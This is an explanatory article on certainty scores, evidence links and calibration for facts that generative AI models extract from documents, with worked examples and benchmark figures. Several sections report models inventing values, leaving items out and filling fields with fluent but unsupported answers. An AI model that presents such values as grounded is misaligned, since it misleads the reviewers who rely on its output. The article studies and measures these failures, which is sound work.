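# Certainty scores and evidence links for facts extracted by generative AI

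## What an extracted fact is and how it can be wrong

Information extraction turns documents written for people into records that a computer can sort, search and add up. An accounts department might extract the supplier, date and total from every invoice, and a team reviewing medical trials might extract each trial's sample size, treatments and results. Clerks and researchers have long done this by hand or with programs built for one kind of form. Generative AI models, the kind behind chatbots, can now do it for documents of almost any layout, given only a list of what to look for.

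An extracted fact is an item that a model returns as stated in a given document. It can come with a certainty score, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the fact is correct, and an evidence link, which points to the exact words, table cell or page region offered as its source. Neither is much use until we know what "correct" means and what kinds of mistake can occur.

### From document to record

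*ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as producing a JSON object (a plain-text list of named values) from a PDF and a schema. The schema lists the requested fields, each with a name, a type such as "number" or "date", and a description. The description may also specify when to leave the field empty or what counts as evidence. Each value can include a page number or the coordinates of a box on the page.

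The model receives either text extracted from the document or the document file itself. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) ran each article through a program that rebuilds its reading order, tables and formulas, then gave the models only the resulting text. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) sent the models the PDF. Some newer systems are agents that can return to a page, run small programs on what they find there and revise the answer.

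The model then generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many providers offer a mode that compiles the schema into a grammar and blocks any token that would break the format. This controls the form of the answer, but not whether its values are correct. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, give the example of a one-sentence invoice for $1,530.00, dated February 12, 2024. The output fits the required format, but it gives the total as 1530.50 and the date as 2024-02-31, a day that does not exist.

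Last, software stores the result, ideally with more than the value alone. *AskChem* (2026) describes a database of 2.4 million claims from chemistry papers that stores each claim with its type, the paper's identifier and a verbatim quote.

Suppose a trial report contains the sentence "412 people were screened and 388 randomised". Screening means checking who is eligible to take part, and randomising means assigning those who enter to a treatment group by chance. The schema has a field for the number randomised, and the model returns 412, with a certainty score of 0.93 and an evidence link to that sentence. The correct answer is 388, but an automatic check would find no error, because 412 is a whole number that appears in the report and the link leads to a real sentence about the right trial. The high score doesn't rule out a mistake either. Even if the scores are calibrated, so that 93 of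 every 100 facts scored 0.93 are correct, the other seven are wrong.

### Fields, relations and claims

The simplest form of fact is a field with its value. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, write it as (*i*, *s* = *v*), meaning that in document *i*, property *s* has value *v*, such as a sample size of 5,417. The document is part of the fact because the same number attached to another paper would be an error.

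A relation links two or more things, such as a company and its owner, or a measure of body weight and a measure of eyesight associated with it. Tan and D'Souza treat a relation as a tuple, an ordered record whose parts must all belong to the same finding. Their most demanding tuple contains a predictor, an outcome, a statistical method, the conditions and the effect size, and it counts as correct only if every part matches. A relation can therefore be false even when the model has found each part correctly, because the parts may belong to different findings.

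That makes relations harder to extract. The follow-up by Tan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and four open-weight models on 52 scientific papers. Single fields reached an F1 of about 65 out of 100, and bound records about 43. (F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the correct answers that it found.) Part of the gap comes from wording. When the scoring also accepted less detailed answers, records that pair a study population with its size or country rose to 71. Records that bind variables to units, methods and effects rose only to 47, so their low score mostly reflects real errors.

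The trial example involves a relation, although it looks like the simple form of one field and one number. "Number randomised" describes the number's role in an event, so the model has to connect the number to the right event. Many fields involve an unstated relation like this.

The third form is a free-standing claim, a short sentence such as "The trial randomised 388 people". It has no field name to fix its meaning, so its wording must supply the whole meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) sets three requirements for claims that a fact-checker can verify one at a time. The claims must be true if the source text is true. Together, they must cover everything verifiable in the text and leave out the rest. Each claim must also keep the context it needs.

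Splitting a sentence into claims requires a rule for when to stop. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into two claims, one for each state. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that the splitting could continue to "California has implemented a ban" and end at "California exists", so they drop smallness as a criterion. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial questions, offers a usable stopping rule. Its instructions are to split a statement wherever one part could be supported and the other rejected. Under this rule, the trial sentence contains two claims, one about screening and one about randomisation. The instructions also require a claim about a number to name the entity, the metric and the value, and to keep any unit, currency, period and date in the original.

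Splitting a sentence into claims can remove context that a claim needs. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence about Albert Einstein's work and prize is split in two, and the second half begins with "He", so nobody can check it until the name is restored. Missing context can also be harder to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith argues for government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and mark it false. They propose writing out the fullest version of the claim, gathering evidence for both versions and comparing the verdicts. They treat missing context as important if restoring it would change the verdict. This doesn't help when the original sentence is itself unclear. Metropolitansky and Larson's system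 discards such sentences, which were at most 5.4% of the total with any model they tried.

### The kinds of error

Most extracted facts are now correct, but each document yields so many that documents with at least one error remain common. Goh and Mueller found that GPT-5 filled 97.9% of fields correctly when extracting personal data from short texts, but with 56 fields per text, it got only 46% of the texts entirely right. The best current systems show the same pattern on harder documents. Zhang and colleagues, whose company LlamaIndex sells one of the systems they tested, built a benchmark of 100 synthetic documents designed to be difficult. The agent Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, averaged an F1 of 93.1 on the values and returned 61 documents without an error. Ordinary paperwork is easier, because the benchmark favours documents that pilot systems got wrong.

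Five kinds of error cover most cases. The trial report can illustrate them all, if it also contains a sentence about recovery.

| Kind of error | What the model returns | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | 400 randomised | no 400 anywhere |
| Misread value | 338 randomised | 388 randomised |
| Right value in the wrong role | 412 randomised | 412 screened |
| Lost qualification | 60% recovered | 60% of those who finished treatment recovered |
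| Omission | nothing | 388 randomised |

Invented facts, often called "hallucinations", get the most attention but may not be the main problem. In one of Goh and Mueller's cases, a shopkeeper phones an insurer about a customer who slipped. GPT-4.1-mini added an insured object with the identifier OBJ-000001, which has no basis in the call. Omissions were more common than inventions in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025), which compared 180 extractions from 30 medical articles with the work of human reviewers. Of 24 faulty extractions, 17 had left something out, and only five contained a value found nowhere in the article. The tools dated from 2024, so the error rate is out of date, but the mix of errors is informative.

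Misreading also seems to cause only a small share of errors, at least when the text is clean. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports, a small open-weight model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, and most of its errors were omissions or values that did not fit the schema. The human extractor similarly read a nodule's three dimensions correctly but failed to enter them in three separate fields.

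In the 412 case, the value is right but its role is wrong, and real systems make the same error. *From archive to resource* (2026), which covers animal studies at the drug company Roche, reports that a model read "Mauritian cynomolgus monkeys" and gave Mauritius as the animals' supplier. *meta-pipe* (2026), a system for automated reviews of trials, tends to swap the intention-to-treat population (everyone randomised) with the per-protocol population (those who followed the treatment as planned). Tan and D'Souza counted such errors, using GPT-5.2 and an open-weight model. Of 4,430 wrong variable pairs, 15.5% were real pairs with predictor and outcome exactly reversed. In a narrower set of 2,403 wrong records, 21.6% had a real pair attached to the wrong method, effect or condition.

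Losing a qualification is a similar error, except that the qualification may be many pages away from the fact. One of Zhang and colleagues' documents is a report of share holdings, followed by amendments. The original table gives the value of one holding as 181,170, and a later table gives it as 164,865. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces the earlier tables in full. A system that does not apply the note returns 181,170, which does appear in the document beside the right company. This one mistake can make 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong.

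Unlike the other errors, an omission may leave no fact to score or link. If the schema has a fixed field and the model leaves it empty, the empty field can still get a score. For example, in a sentence saying the firm Crestview might sell "its stake in us", GPT-4.1-mini listed "us" as a location and listed no company. Goh and Mueller's scoring method gave the empty company field a score of 0.05. But if the model skips the ninth row of a twelve-row table, the output has no entry to flag. Fairly recent models still omit details. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 384 fields from studies of repeat knee surgery. Both models were fully correct in 82% of fields, and most of the errors were missing minor details.

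The obvious automatic check is to search the document for the extracted value. This catches invented numbers, and misread ones unless the wrong number appears elsewhere in the document. It accepts the wrong answers 412 randomised, Mauritius and 181,170 because the search finds them in the text. It can also reject correct answers that have to be calculated. In another of Zhang and colleagues' documents, the system must apply several printed rules and then add 192, 27 and 35 to get the correct answer, 254.

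### Agreement with the source and truth

All five errors are failures to agree with the document. An extracted fact is correct here if the document, read in context, states it, even if the statement is false. Suppose the trial's staff randomised 383 people and a typist wrote 388 in the report. A model that returns 388 has extracted the fact correctly. A model that returned 383, because its training data included another account of the trial, would have made an extraction error even though 383 is the true number.

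For extraction, the second result is worse because it hides the error in the source. The prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by instructing the extracting model to copy claims exactly, even implausible or contradictory ones, and to correct nothing, so that the later check applies to the original statement. Whether an error in the source makes a claim false also depends on how the claim is worded. If 388 is a typing error, "388 people were randomised" is false, but "The report gives 388 as the number randomised" is still true.

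Scoring methods do not always separate whether an extraction matches its document from whether the document is correct. In some of their prompts, Goh and Mueller ask a checking model how certain it is that an output is "correct, complete, and factually accurate". A low answer could mean that the extraction departs from the document or that the document itself looks doubtful.

Documents sometimes contain contradictory information. Goh and Mueller found a lease in a public test set that states a term of five years but gives dates spanning six, from January 1, 2009 to December 31, 2014. A registration certificate in the same file gives the end date as December 31, 2013. The test set's reference label, the answer treated as correct, was 2014. A model that returned 2013 would have been marked wrong, even though the certificate and the five-year term both support that answer.

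## The argument for attaching both a score and a link

Some extracted facts are wrong, the wrong ones read like the right ones, and there are too many to recheck by hand. A reviewer can use a certainty score to decide which facts to check and an evidence link to check them quickly. Neither can replace the other, so the argument concludes that every extracted fact needs both. Each step of this argument is open to objection, and for some kinds of work the objections outweigh it.

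### Whether errors still matter

Models may already be accurate enough that extracted facts need neither a certainty score nor an evidence link. Zhang and colleagues report that many extractors score above 95% on older benchmarks. On the group's own documents, which are deliberately difficult, the agent Codex running GPT-6 Astra averaged an F1 of 96.3.

Whether 97.9% accuracy per field is enough depends on how many fields must be correct together. If each of *n* fields is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the whole record is correct with probability *pⁿ*. For Goh and Mueller's 56-field texts, this gives 0.979⁵⁶, or about 30%. They found that 46% were fully correct, so the errors must have been concentrated in some texts. With independent errors, field accuracy would have to be about 99.98% for 99% of such records to have no mistakes.

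Newer models don't always make fewer errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 Vectara leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarise a given document. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had 5.6%. Models have more room to invent claims when they write a summary than when they fill in a form, so these rates don't apply directly to extraction, but they make it risky to assume that the next model will solve the problem.

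The objection holds when a mistake does little harm. If a wrong tag in an archive only wastes a few seconds of someone's search, there is no reason to pay for scores and reviewers.

### Errors that look right

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) argues that a silently wrong value is more dangerous than a missing one, which is at least visible. It also argues that the task itself leads models to produce such values, because a model given a field to fill tends to fill it even when the document contains nothing to put there.

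*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes the risk as "a fluent but unsupported value". The paper used a model to draft records about research papers, then checked 372 of the values against those papers. It found 19 wrong, all in the "provenance" field, where the model had entered "mixed" although the papers pointed to "human" or "AI-generated". "Mixed" is an unremarkable answer, and a reader of the finished record would have had no reason to doubt it. But the example also weakens the case for scores, because anyone who notices such a regular pattern can recheck that one field without them.

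People seem to miss errors in fluent text. *One note in three* (2026), a study of medical notes written by AI, cites a vendor's comparison in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of that gap may come from false alarms, and the vendor has an interest in showing a large gap.

### Why not check everything

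Full review is safer for small jobs, because a reviewer who checks every value can't be misled by a high score. A team extracting a dozen fields from 30 trials has 360 values and should check them all.

Zhang and colleagues' 100 documents contain 144,141 values. Checking them at ten seconds each would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The same company met this problem when it built an earlier benchmark, *ExtractBench*, which is unrelated to Ferguson and colleagues' work of the same name. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) needed correct answers for 370 documents and judged it prohibitive to check every field by hand, so people did that only for 169 scanned forms. For the other real documents, the team in effect used agreement between extraction systems as a crude score to decide where a person looked. Several systems answered independently, the team provisionally accepted any value on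 which all of them agreed, and a reviewer settled the disputes that came from model errors.

The only reply to this objection is cost. Accepting some facts unread means accepting some errors, and finding an omitted table row may require reading the whole source.

### What each can do without the other

Scores can separate correct facts from incorrect ones well enough to save reviewers work. Kumar scored fields that GPT-4o had extracted from invoices. About 73% of all the fields were correct, compared with 99.1% of those in the highest band of scores. The test set had only 267 fields, and GPT-4o is an old model, but a reviewer could reasonably have skipped the fields in that band and spent the time checking the rest.

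Suppose instead that every fact has a link and no score. Each fact is quick to check, but the reviewer has 144,141 links and no order in which to open them. A program could follow the links, as in a worked example from *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026). The program tests an extracted total of €1,234.56 in four ways: whether the figure appears in the text (worth 0.30), whether it follows the label "Total Due:" (0.40), whether it is a well-formed amount (0.15) and whether it is plausible for such a document (0.15). The total passes every test and gets 1.00. A plausible subtotal from another line would fail the label test and get 0.60. This is a sensible use of the source text, but it produces a score, so it doesn't show that links alone are enough. The weights are also only illustrative, so the 1.00 isn't a measured probability.

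If a value has a low score and no link, the reviewer may have to search a hundred pages to check it. An auditor who questions an accepted value a year later has the same problem. A link is useful even when the fact is right. Abbott, Chinta and Steinmetz (2024) were designing tools for analysts who track the spread of nuclear weapons. Their paper, *Automated Attribution to Identified Sources (AAIS)*, argues that a correct answer is useless to these analysts if its source is unknown, because they need to know who is claiming what. A score alone is enough only when nobody will look at individual facts, for example when a researcher drops every fact scored below 0.9 and counts the rest.

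How much time a link saves depends on how precisely it points to the evidence. In Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues' tests, the best system reached an F1 of 84.9 for giving a correct value with the right page, but only 46.4 for giving it with the right words. Some facts have no single passage to link to. Zhang and colleagues found that agents tended to cite labels printed in the document and to leave calculated values without evidence. A statement that a paper does *not* report something has no passage to cite, and for these statements *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* used targeted searches of the paper instead.

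### When the value and the link disagree

A value and its link can also be wrong independently of each other. In the share-holdings report described earlier, the outdated figure of 181,170 is on page 5 and the correct figure of 164,865 is on page 32. A link is right in this case if it leads to the table that shows which figure is correct.

| | Link to page 32 (right) | Link to page 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
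| **164,865 (right)** | The reviewer sees 164,865 and accepts it. | The reviewer sees 181,170 and may "correct" a correct value. |
| **181,170 (wrong)** | The reviewer sees 164,865 and fixes the error. | The reviewer sees 181,170 and accepts the error. |

The bottom right cell is the worst, because the link seems to confirm the mistake. A low score could still make the reviewer suspicious enough to find the note about restated tables on page 2. In the bottom left cell, the link is all the reviewer needs, if something prompts them to open it.

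Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, report figures that let us calculate how often each case occurs. They had Gemini 3 Flash extract fields from invoices and other business documents, and trained a small model to find each value's place on the page. Of 15,291 fields, about 56% had the right value and the right place, 4% had the right value but the wrong place, 30% had the wrong value but the right place, and 10% had both wrong. About three quarters of the wrong values therefore came with a link to the right place, which is encouraging for links. However, some of these errors may be matters of format, because a value counted as wrong if it differed from the reference label in anything beyond capitals and spaces.

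Before training, the same small model linked 58% of fields to the wrong place in the source, but about half of those fields still had the right value. A wrong link was therefore weak evidence that the value was wrong, so Harikrishnan and colleagues score each field's value and place separately.

### False security

A certainty score can make a wrong fact look safer than it would without one. Harikrishnan and colleagues found that 94.5% of the values scored 0.90 or more were correct on documents like those used to train the scoring. On shareholding notices of a kind the scoring had not been trained on, 81.9% were correct. Since 77.2% of all values in those notices were correct, a high score meant very little, and a user could not have told this from the scores themselves.

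The usual remedy is to label a sample of the new documents and adjust the scoring to fit them. Adjusting with 117 labelled fields from the notices raised the AUROC of the value scores (the chance that a random correct value outscores a random wrong one) from 0.605 to 0.799. But on a set of registration forms for foreign agents, adjusting with 124 labelled fields lowered it from 0.841 to 0.745, so the remedy only partly answers this objection. A score that hasn't been tested on the kind of document at hand may be worse than no score, and even a tested score can change how carefully people read.

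### Before generative models

Both ideas predate generative AI. In 2004, Culotta and McCallum tested confidence scores on 2,187 contact records from web pages and emails in *Confidence Estimation for Information Extraction*. Their program labelled each word as part of a first name, a job title or one of 23 other fields, and could assign a probability to every possible labelling of a record. To score a field, they added the probabilities of all the labellings that contained exactly that field. They ranked the fields by score and measured how well the ranking put correct fields first. Average precision was 97.6%, against 85.8% for random scores. They proposed using the scores to drop doubtful fields, to direct a user to the least certain field, and to inform later analysis of the data. Kristjansson, Culotta and colleagues built an interface for the second use, in which a user could quickly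 verify and correct a form that the program had filled in.

Ten years later, Google researchers did something similar for the web. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) collected 1.6 billion facts, such as a person's place of birth, and gave each a probability. About 271 million scored 0.9 or higher, and about 90% of the facts scored 0.9 were true, judged mainly against an existing database. The companion paper, *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues), describes how the team also kept the web address, the context and the name of the extracting program for each fact. So these facts had both a score and a source. In Wikidata, an open database that volunteers have edited since 2012, editors can attach references to a statement but not a probability.

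Google's probability measured whether a fact was true, though, not whether a document stated it. Two web pages suggested that the hockey player Barry Richter had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and the extractors gave this a probability of 0.14. The system raised it to 0.61 because Richter was born and raised in Madison. That is reasonable for a database of facts about the world, but a score for a fact extracted from a document should not rise because of something the document doesn't contain.

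Culotta and McCallum's program could only label words already on the page, so the position of those words served as the link to the evidence. It could pick the wrong words or give them the wrong label, but it could not invent a phone number. A generative model writes the value itself, so it can convert a date or add up three figures, but it can also make something up.

Finding the link then becomes a separate task. When Harikrishnan and colleagues searched the page for each extracted value, they found no match for 7.5% of fields. In one column of currencies, the search failed for 688 of 1,263 values because the extractor had rewritten them in a standard form. The vision models and coding agents that Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues tested returned no evidence by default. Scoring also becomes harder, because the probability that a model will write certain words is not the probability that those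 words are correct.

### What two products tell their users

Box, a company that stores business documents, offers an extraction service that can return a score between 0 and 1 for each field. Its documentation defines the score as an estimate of how likely the value is to be correct. Box suggests accepting values that score 0.90 or above, verifying those from 0.70 to 0.89 and reviewing anything lower. It warns that even a very high score does not guarantee a correct value and that customers should validate critical data whatever the score. It also says that a score of 0.70 might be enough for tagging a content library but not for financial data from an invoice.

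Box gives no figures for how often values scored 0.90 are correct. It sensibly advises customers to track this themselves. The service doesn't save the scores, so customers who want to track accuracy have to store them from the start. The sample response in the documentation includes a score for each field but no link to a passage.

Relativity makes software for lawyers, including a product that extracts facts from case documents. In *Generative AI considerations in aiR for Case Strategy*, updated in April 2026, the company warns that the system may omit an important fact, misstate one or make one up. It reports very little evidence of these errors in testing, but still strongly recommends that an attorney or administrator review the output. The number of facts, their wording and their scores can change between runs.

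The company's example of a scoring error is a low score for a key fact, which suggests that the scores rate a fact's importance to the case, not its chance of being correct. A lawyer could easily misread a high score as a sign of accuracy and check the wrong facts. The software also builds witness summaries from the extracted facts and short document summaries, without returning to the full text, so an error that the reviewer misses can pass into a witness summary.

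## What it means for a certainty score to be calibrated

Box's advice to accept values scored 0.90 or above makes sense only if about nine in ten of those values are correct. Scores are calibrated when they match the share of values that are correct. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of scores, and anyone can test it by checking enough of the facts. Calibrated scores can still be useless for deciding which facts to review.

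### The definition

Scores are calibrated if, for every value *p* that the system gives,

*P*(correct | score = *p*) = *p*.

The vertical bar means "given that". Of all the facts that get a score of 0.7, 70% must be correct, and the share of correct facts must match the score at every other value in use. The probability refers to some population of facts, such as all the fields in one company's invoices, so a system can be calibrated on one population and not on another.

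Calibration is different from accuracy, which is the share of facts that are correct. A system that scores every fact 0.6 is calibrated if 60% of them are correct, despite its low accuracy. One that scores every fact 0.8 when 99% are correct is more accurate but isn't calibrated, because its scores are too low. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found this underconfidence in language models doing school mathematics. They asked each model the same question 50 times, took the most common answer and used its share of the 50 as the score. When models without chat training worked through the problems step by step, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share was well below 100%.

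Calibration is also different from ranking. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes absolute scores, which should match observed accuracy, from relative scores, which only need to put facts in the right order. Halving a set of calibrated scores would make them too low but keep the facts in the same order. A good ranking is enough for a reviewer who only has time to check the 50 lowest-scoring facts, but estimating how many errors remain among the unchecked facts also requires calibration.

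### A worked example

Suppose a system returns 100 facts and uses only two scores.

| Score | Facts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The system is overconfident at 0.9 and slightly underconfident at 0.6. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the two gaps, weighting each by its share of the facts: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

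The Brier score is the average squared difference between each fact's certainty score and its outcome, which is 1 if the fact is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct fact scored 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum of squares, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 60 facts in the first row add 48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 = 10.2, and the 40 in the second add 26 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.36 = 9.2. The total is 19.4 over 100 facts, which gives a Brier score of 0.194. Lower is better for both measures.

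AUROC compares every correct fact with every wrong one, which here makes 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs. The correct fact has the higher score in 672 pairs, and the two scores tie in 940. Counting each tie as half a pair gives 1,142 out of 1,924, or 0.59, only a little better than chance.

The overconfidence at 0.9 is probably real, but the underconfidence at 0.6 may be due to chance. If facts scored 0.9 were correct 90% of the time, 60 of them would include about 54 correct ones, give or take two or three, so 48 is too few to attribute to chance. At 0.6, the expected number is 24, give or take three, and 26 is within that range.

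### How ECE can mislead

Real systems give many different scores, so ECE groups them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. Geng and colleagues warn that the result depends on bin width. If the example had one bin for everything, the average score would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.74, and ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0.04 because the two errors partly cancel. Very narrow bins can make ECE too high because each one holds few facts. With only ten facts in a bin, perfectly calibrated scores of 0.9 would still differ from the observed accuracy by 0.07 on average, through chance alone.

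A vendor can also game ECE. Suppose the vendor adds 60 fields that are always right, such as the file name, and scores them 0.9 as well. Now 108 of the 120 facts scored 0.9 are correct, which is exactly 90%, so ECE drops to 0.0125 and hides the overconfidence about the original 60 facts. If the vendor had correctly scored the new fields 1, ECE would have been 0.05.

The Brier score gets worse with the same trick. An easy field costs 0.01 if it has a score of 0.9 and nothing if it has a score of 1, so the average over all 160 facts is 0.125 with the false scores and 0.121 with the honest ones. The reason is general. Suppose that, given everything the system knows, a fact has probability *q* of being correct, and the system gives it the score *s*. The expected cost is

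*q*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *q*)*s*² = (*s* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last part doesn't depend on the score, and the part before it is zero when *s* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the best choice is always to report *q*. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is another.

Although the Brier score is proper, a vendor can still improve its result by picking easy documents. Adding the 60 easy fields, honestly scored, cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.121, although nothing had changed for the original 100 facts. Brier scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same facts.

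### Calibrated and useless

The simplest way to get a perfect ECE is to give every fact the same score, equal to the share of facts that are correct. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a forecaster who announces the year's average chance of rain every day is trivially calibrated. In the worked example, the equivalent is to score every fact 0.74. The table compares this constant score with the original scores and with corrected ones, which replace 0.9 with 0.80 and 0.6 with 0.65.

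| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.194 | 0.59 |
| 0.74 for every fact | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.187 | 0.59 |

The flat score does better than the original scores on both ECE and Brier score, but it can't help anyone decide which fact to check first. The original scores help a little with that, even though their values are wrong. So anyone comparing systems needs AUROC as well as a measure of calibration.

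In practice, correcting a model's scores can make them nearly the same for every claim. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) splits models' answers to trivia questions into single claims and scores each one. For Llama-3.1, a small open-weight model from 2024, one correction method brought ECE down to 0.013, which looks excellent. But AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance, and the Brier score was 0.249, almost exactly the 0.25 that scoring every claim 0.5 would give. The raw scores barely distinguished true claims from false ones (their AUROC was 0.532), so the best correction available was to make them all nearly equal.

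In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found the same thing across languages. Their score compares the probability a model assigns to a statement after an instruction to write something factual with the probability it assigns after an instruction to write something false. They tested it on true and false statements in eight languages. By ECE, it worked best in Hindi (0.060) and Thai (0.064) and worst in English (0.158). By AUROC, it worked best in English (0.78) and worst in Hindi (0.58) and Thai (0.60). The statements tested what the model had memorised, not how well it read a document, but a buyer of extraction software who asks only about calibration could likewise choose a score that is poor at separating true facts from false ones.

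### One field or one language

The average ECE over Srey and colleagues' eight languages was 0.115, which is not representative of either English or Hindi. Calibration can also differ between fields. Suppose a system gives a score of 0.9 to 50 dates and 50 amounts, and all of the dates but only 40 of the amounts are correct. The scores are calibrated overall, because 90 of the 100 values are correct, but an amount scored 0.9 is right only 80% of the time. In accounts, mistakes in the amounts are probably the most harmful.

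A stricter definition requires *P*(correct | score = *p*, group = *g*) = *p* in every group *g* that matters to the user. When the groups overlap, as fields, languages and suppliers do, this is usually called multicalibration. It takes many labelled facts to check. If the true accuracy is 90%, the accuracy measured on a sample of 50 facts can easily fall anywhere from 82% to 98%. Even that rough check would take 2,800 labelled values for the 56 fields in Goh and Mueller's texts, and more if they were also split by language. A sensible user would separately check the few fields where errors do the most harm and pool the rest.

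### Whole records

Calibrated field scores also don't show how many records are free of errors. If a record has 20 fields, each with a calibrated score of 0.98, and errors are independent, multiplying the scores as for Goh and Mueller's texts gives a 67% chance that the whole record is correct. If errors aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 60%, when no record has more than one error, to 98%, when every record with an error has all 20 fields wrong. The field scores are equally well calibrated in all these cases.

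Abbasli and colleagues combine the scores of several claims by taking their average or their minimum. For a record with 20 fields, each scored 0.98, both methods give 0.98. That score may be fine for ranking records, but it is far too high as a probability that the whole record is correct, unless errors cluster heavily. A user who needs that probability has to compare record scores with a sample of whole records that people have checked.

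### What a probability means for one fact

In the trial example, the extracted answer was 412, with a score of 0.93, but the correct answer was 388. It may seem odd to call a wrong answer "93% likely" to be correct, because the correct answer was already fixed when the model read the document, unlike whether it will rain tomorrow.

Geng and colleagues separate uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. Only the second kind can be removed with more data. Unless the document itself is ambiguous, a score for an extracted fact reflects this second kind, and reading the passage removes it. Until someone reads it, a score of 0.93 is best understood to mean that 93% of the facts the scoring method can't tell apart from this one are correct.

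Different methods group the facts differently, so one fact can have several calibrated scores. A fact from the first row of the worked example has a flat score of 0.74 and a corrected score of 0.80. Both are calibrated, but neither is the true probability of that fact. The corrected score uses more information, so it has the better Brier score.

This matters when a reviewer knows something that the scoring method didn't use. Suppose another page of the trial report lists the two treatment groups, and their sizes add up to 388, which contradicts the extracted number. Among facts scored 0.93 that the same document contradicts elsewhere, far fewer than 93% will be correct. The reviewer should then stop relying on the 0.93 for this fact, even though nothing is wrong with the calibration.

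### Recalibrating raw scores

If raw scores are systematically too high or too low, labelled examples can be used to correct them. People take a sample of documents like the ones the system will process and mark each extracted fact as right or wrong. A program then uses part of the sample to fit a curve that converts raw scores into observed accuracy. The rest of the sample is used to test whether the curve works on facts it wasn't fitted to. If it does, every new score is converted with the curve before anyone uses it. The three common methods differ in the shape of curve they allow.

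Temperature scaling adjusts scores using one number, the temperature *T*. It converts a score *s* into log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which are 0 for a score of 0.5 and grow without limit as the score approaches 1. It then divides the log-odds by *T* and converts the result back into a score. A *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves every score away from it. The program picks the *T* with the lowest log loss on the labelled facts. In the worked example this is about 1.5, which turns 0.9 into 0.81, close to the observed 0.80. It also turns 0.6 into 0.57, further from the observed 0.65, because no single temperature can lower one of these scores and raise the other.

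Platt scaling multiplies a score's log-odds by *a* and adds *b*, where both numbers are adjustable. With *a* = 0.43 and *b* = 0.45, the scores in the example become 0.80 and 0.65, which matches the data exactly. But the gap at 0.6 may have been due to chance, in which case the curve is fitted to noise in this sample.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of correct facts never falls as the raw score rises. It sorts the labelled facts by raw score and finds the share correct at each score. Wherever the share drops from one score to the next, the method merges the two groups and uses their joint share, repeating this until no drops remain. Suppose there are 20 facts at each of the scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with 12, 11 and 17 correct. The share drops from 0.60 to 0.55 between the first two groups, so both get 23/40, or 0.575. The third gets 0.85. This method can follow almost any pattern,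 but it needs more labels than the others. For example, if only eight labelled facts had the top score and all eight were correct, it would give every later fact with that score a 1.

The three methods barely change how the facts are ranked, and AUROC depends only on that ranking. Temperature scaling preserves the ranking because its curve always rises, as does Platt scaling's when *a* is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, as it did between 0.5 and 0.7, but it never puts a lower-scored fact above a higher-scored one. Recalibration therefore makes the scores match how often the facts are right without making the system any better at telling right facts from wrong ones.

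Fitting a separate curve for each field, however, can change the ranking. In the example of dates and amounts, the dates would move from 0.9 to 1 and the amounts from 0.9 to 0.8. Facts that had all been tied would now be ranked with dates above amounts, and AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.78. The adjustment that Harikrishnan and colleagues made for shareholding notices also improved the ranking, so it must have done more than rescale the old scores with a single temperature.

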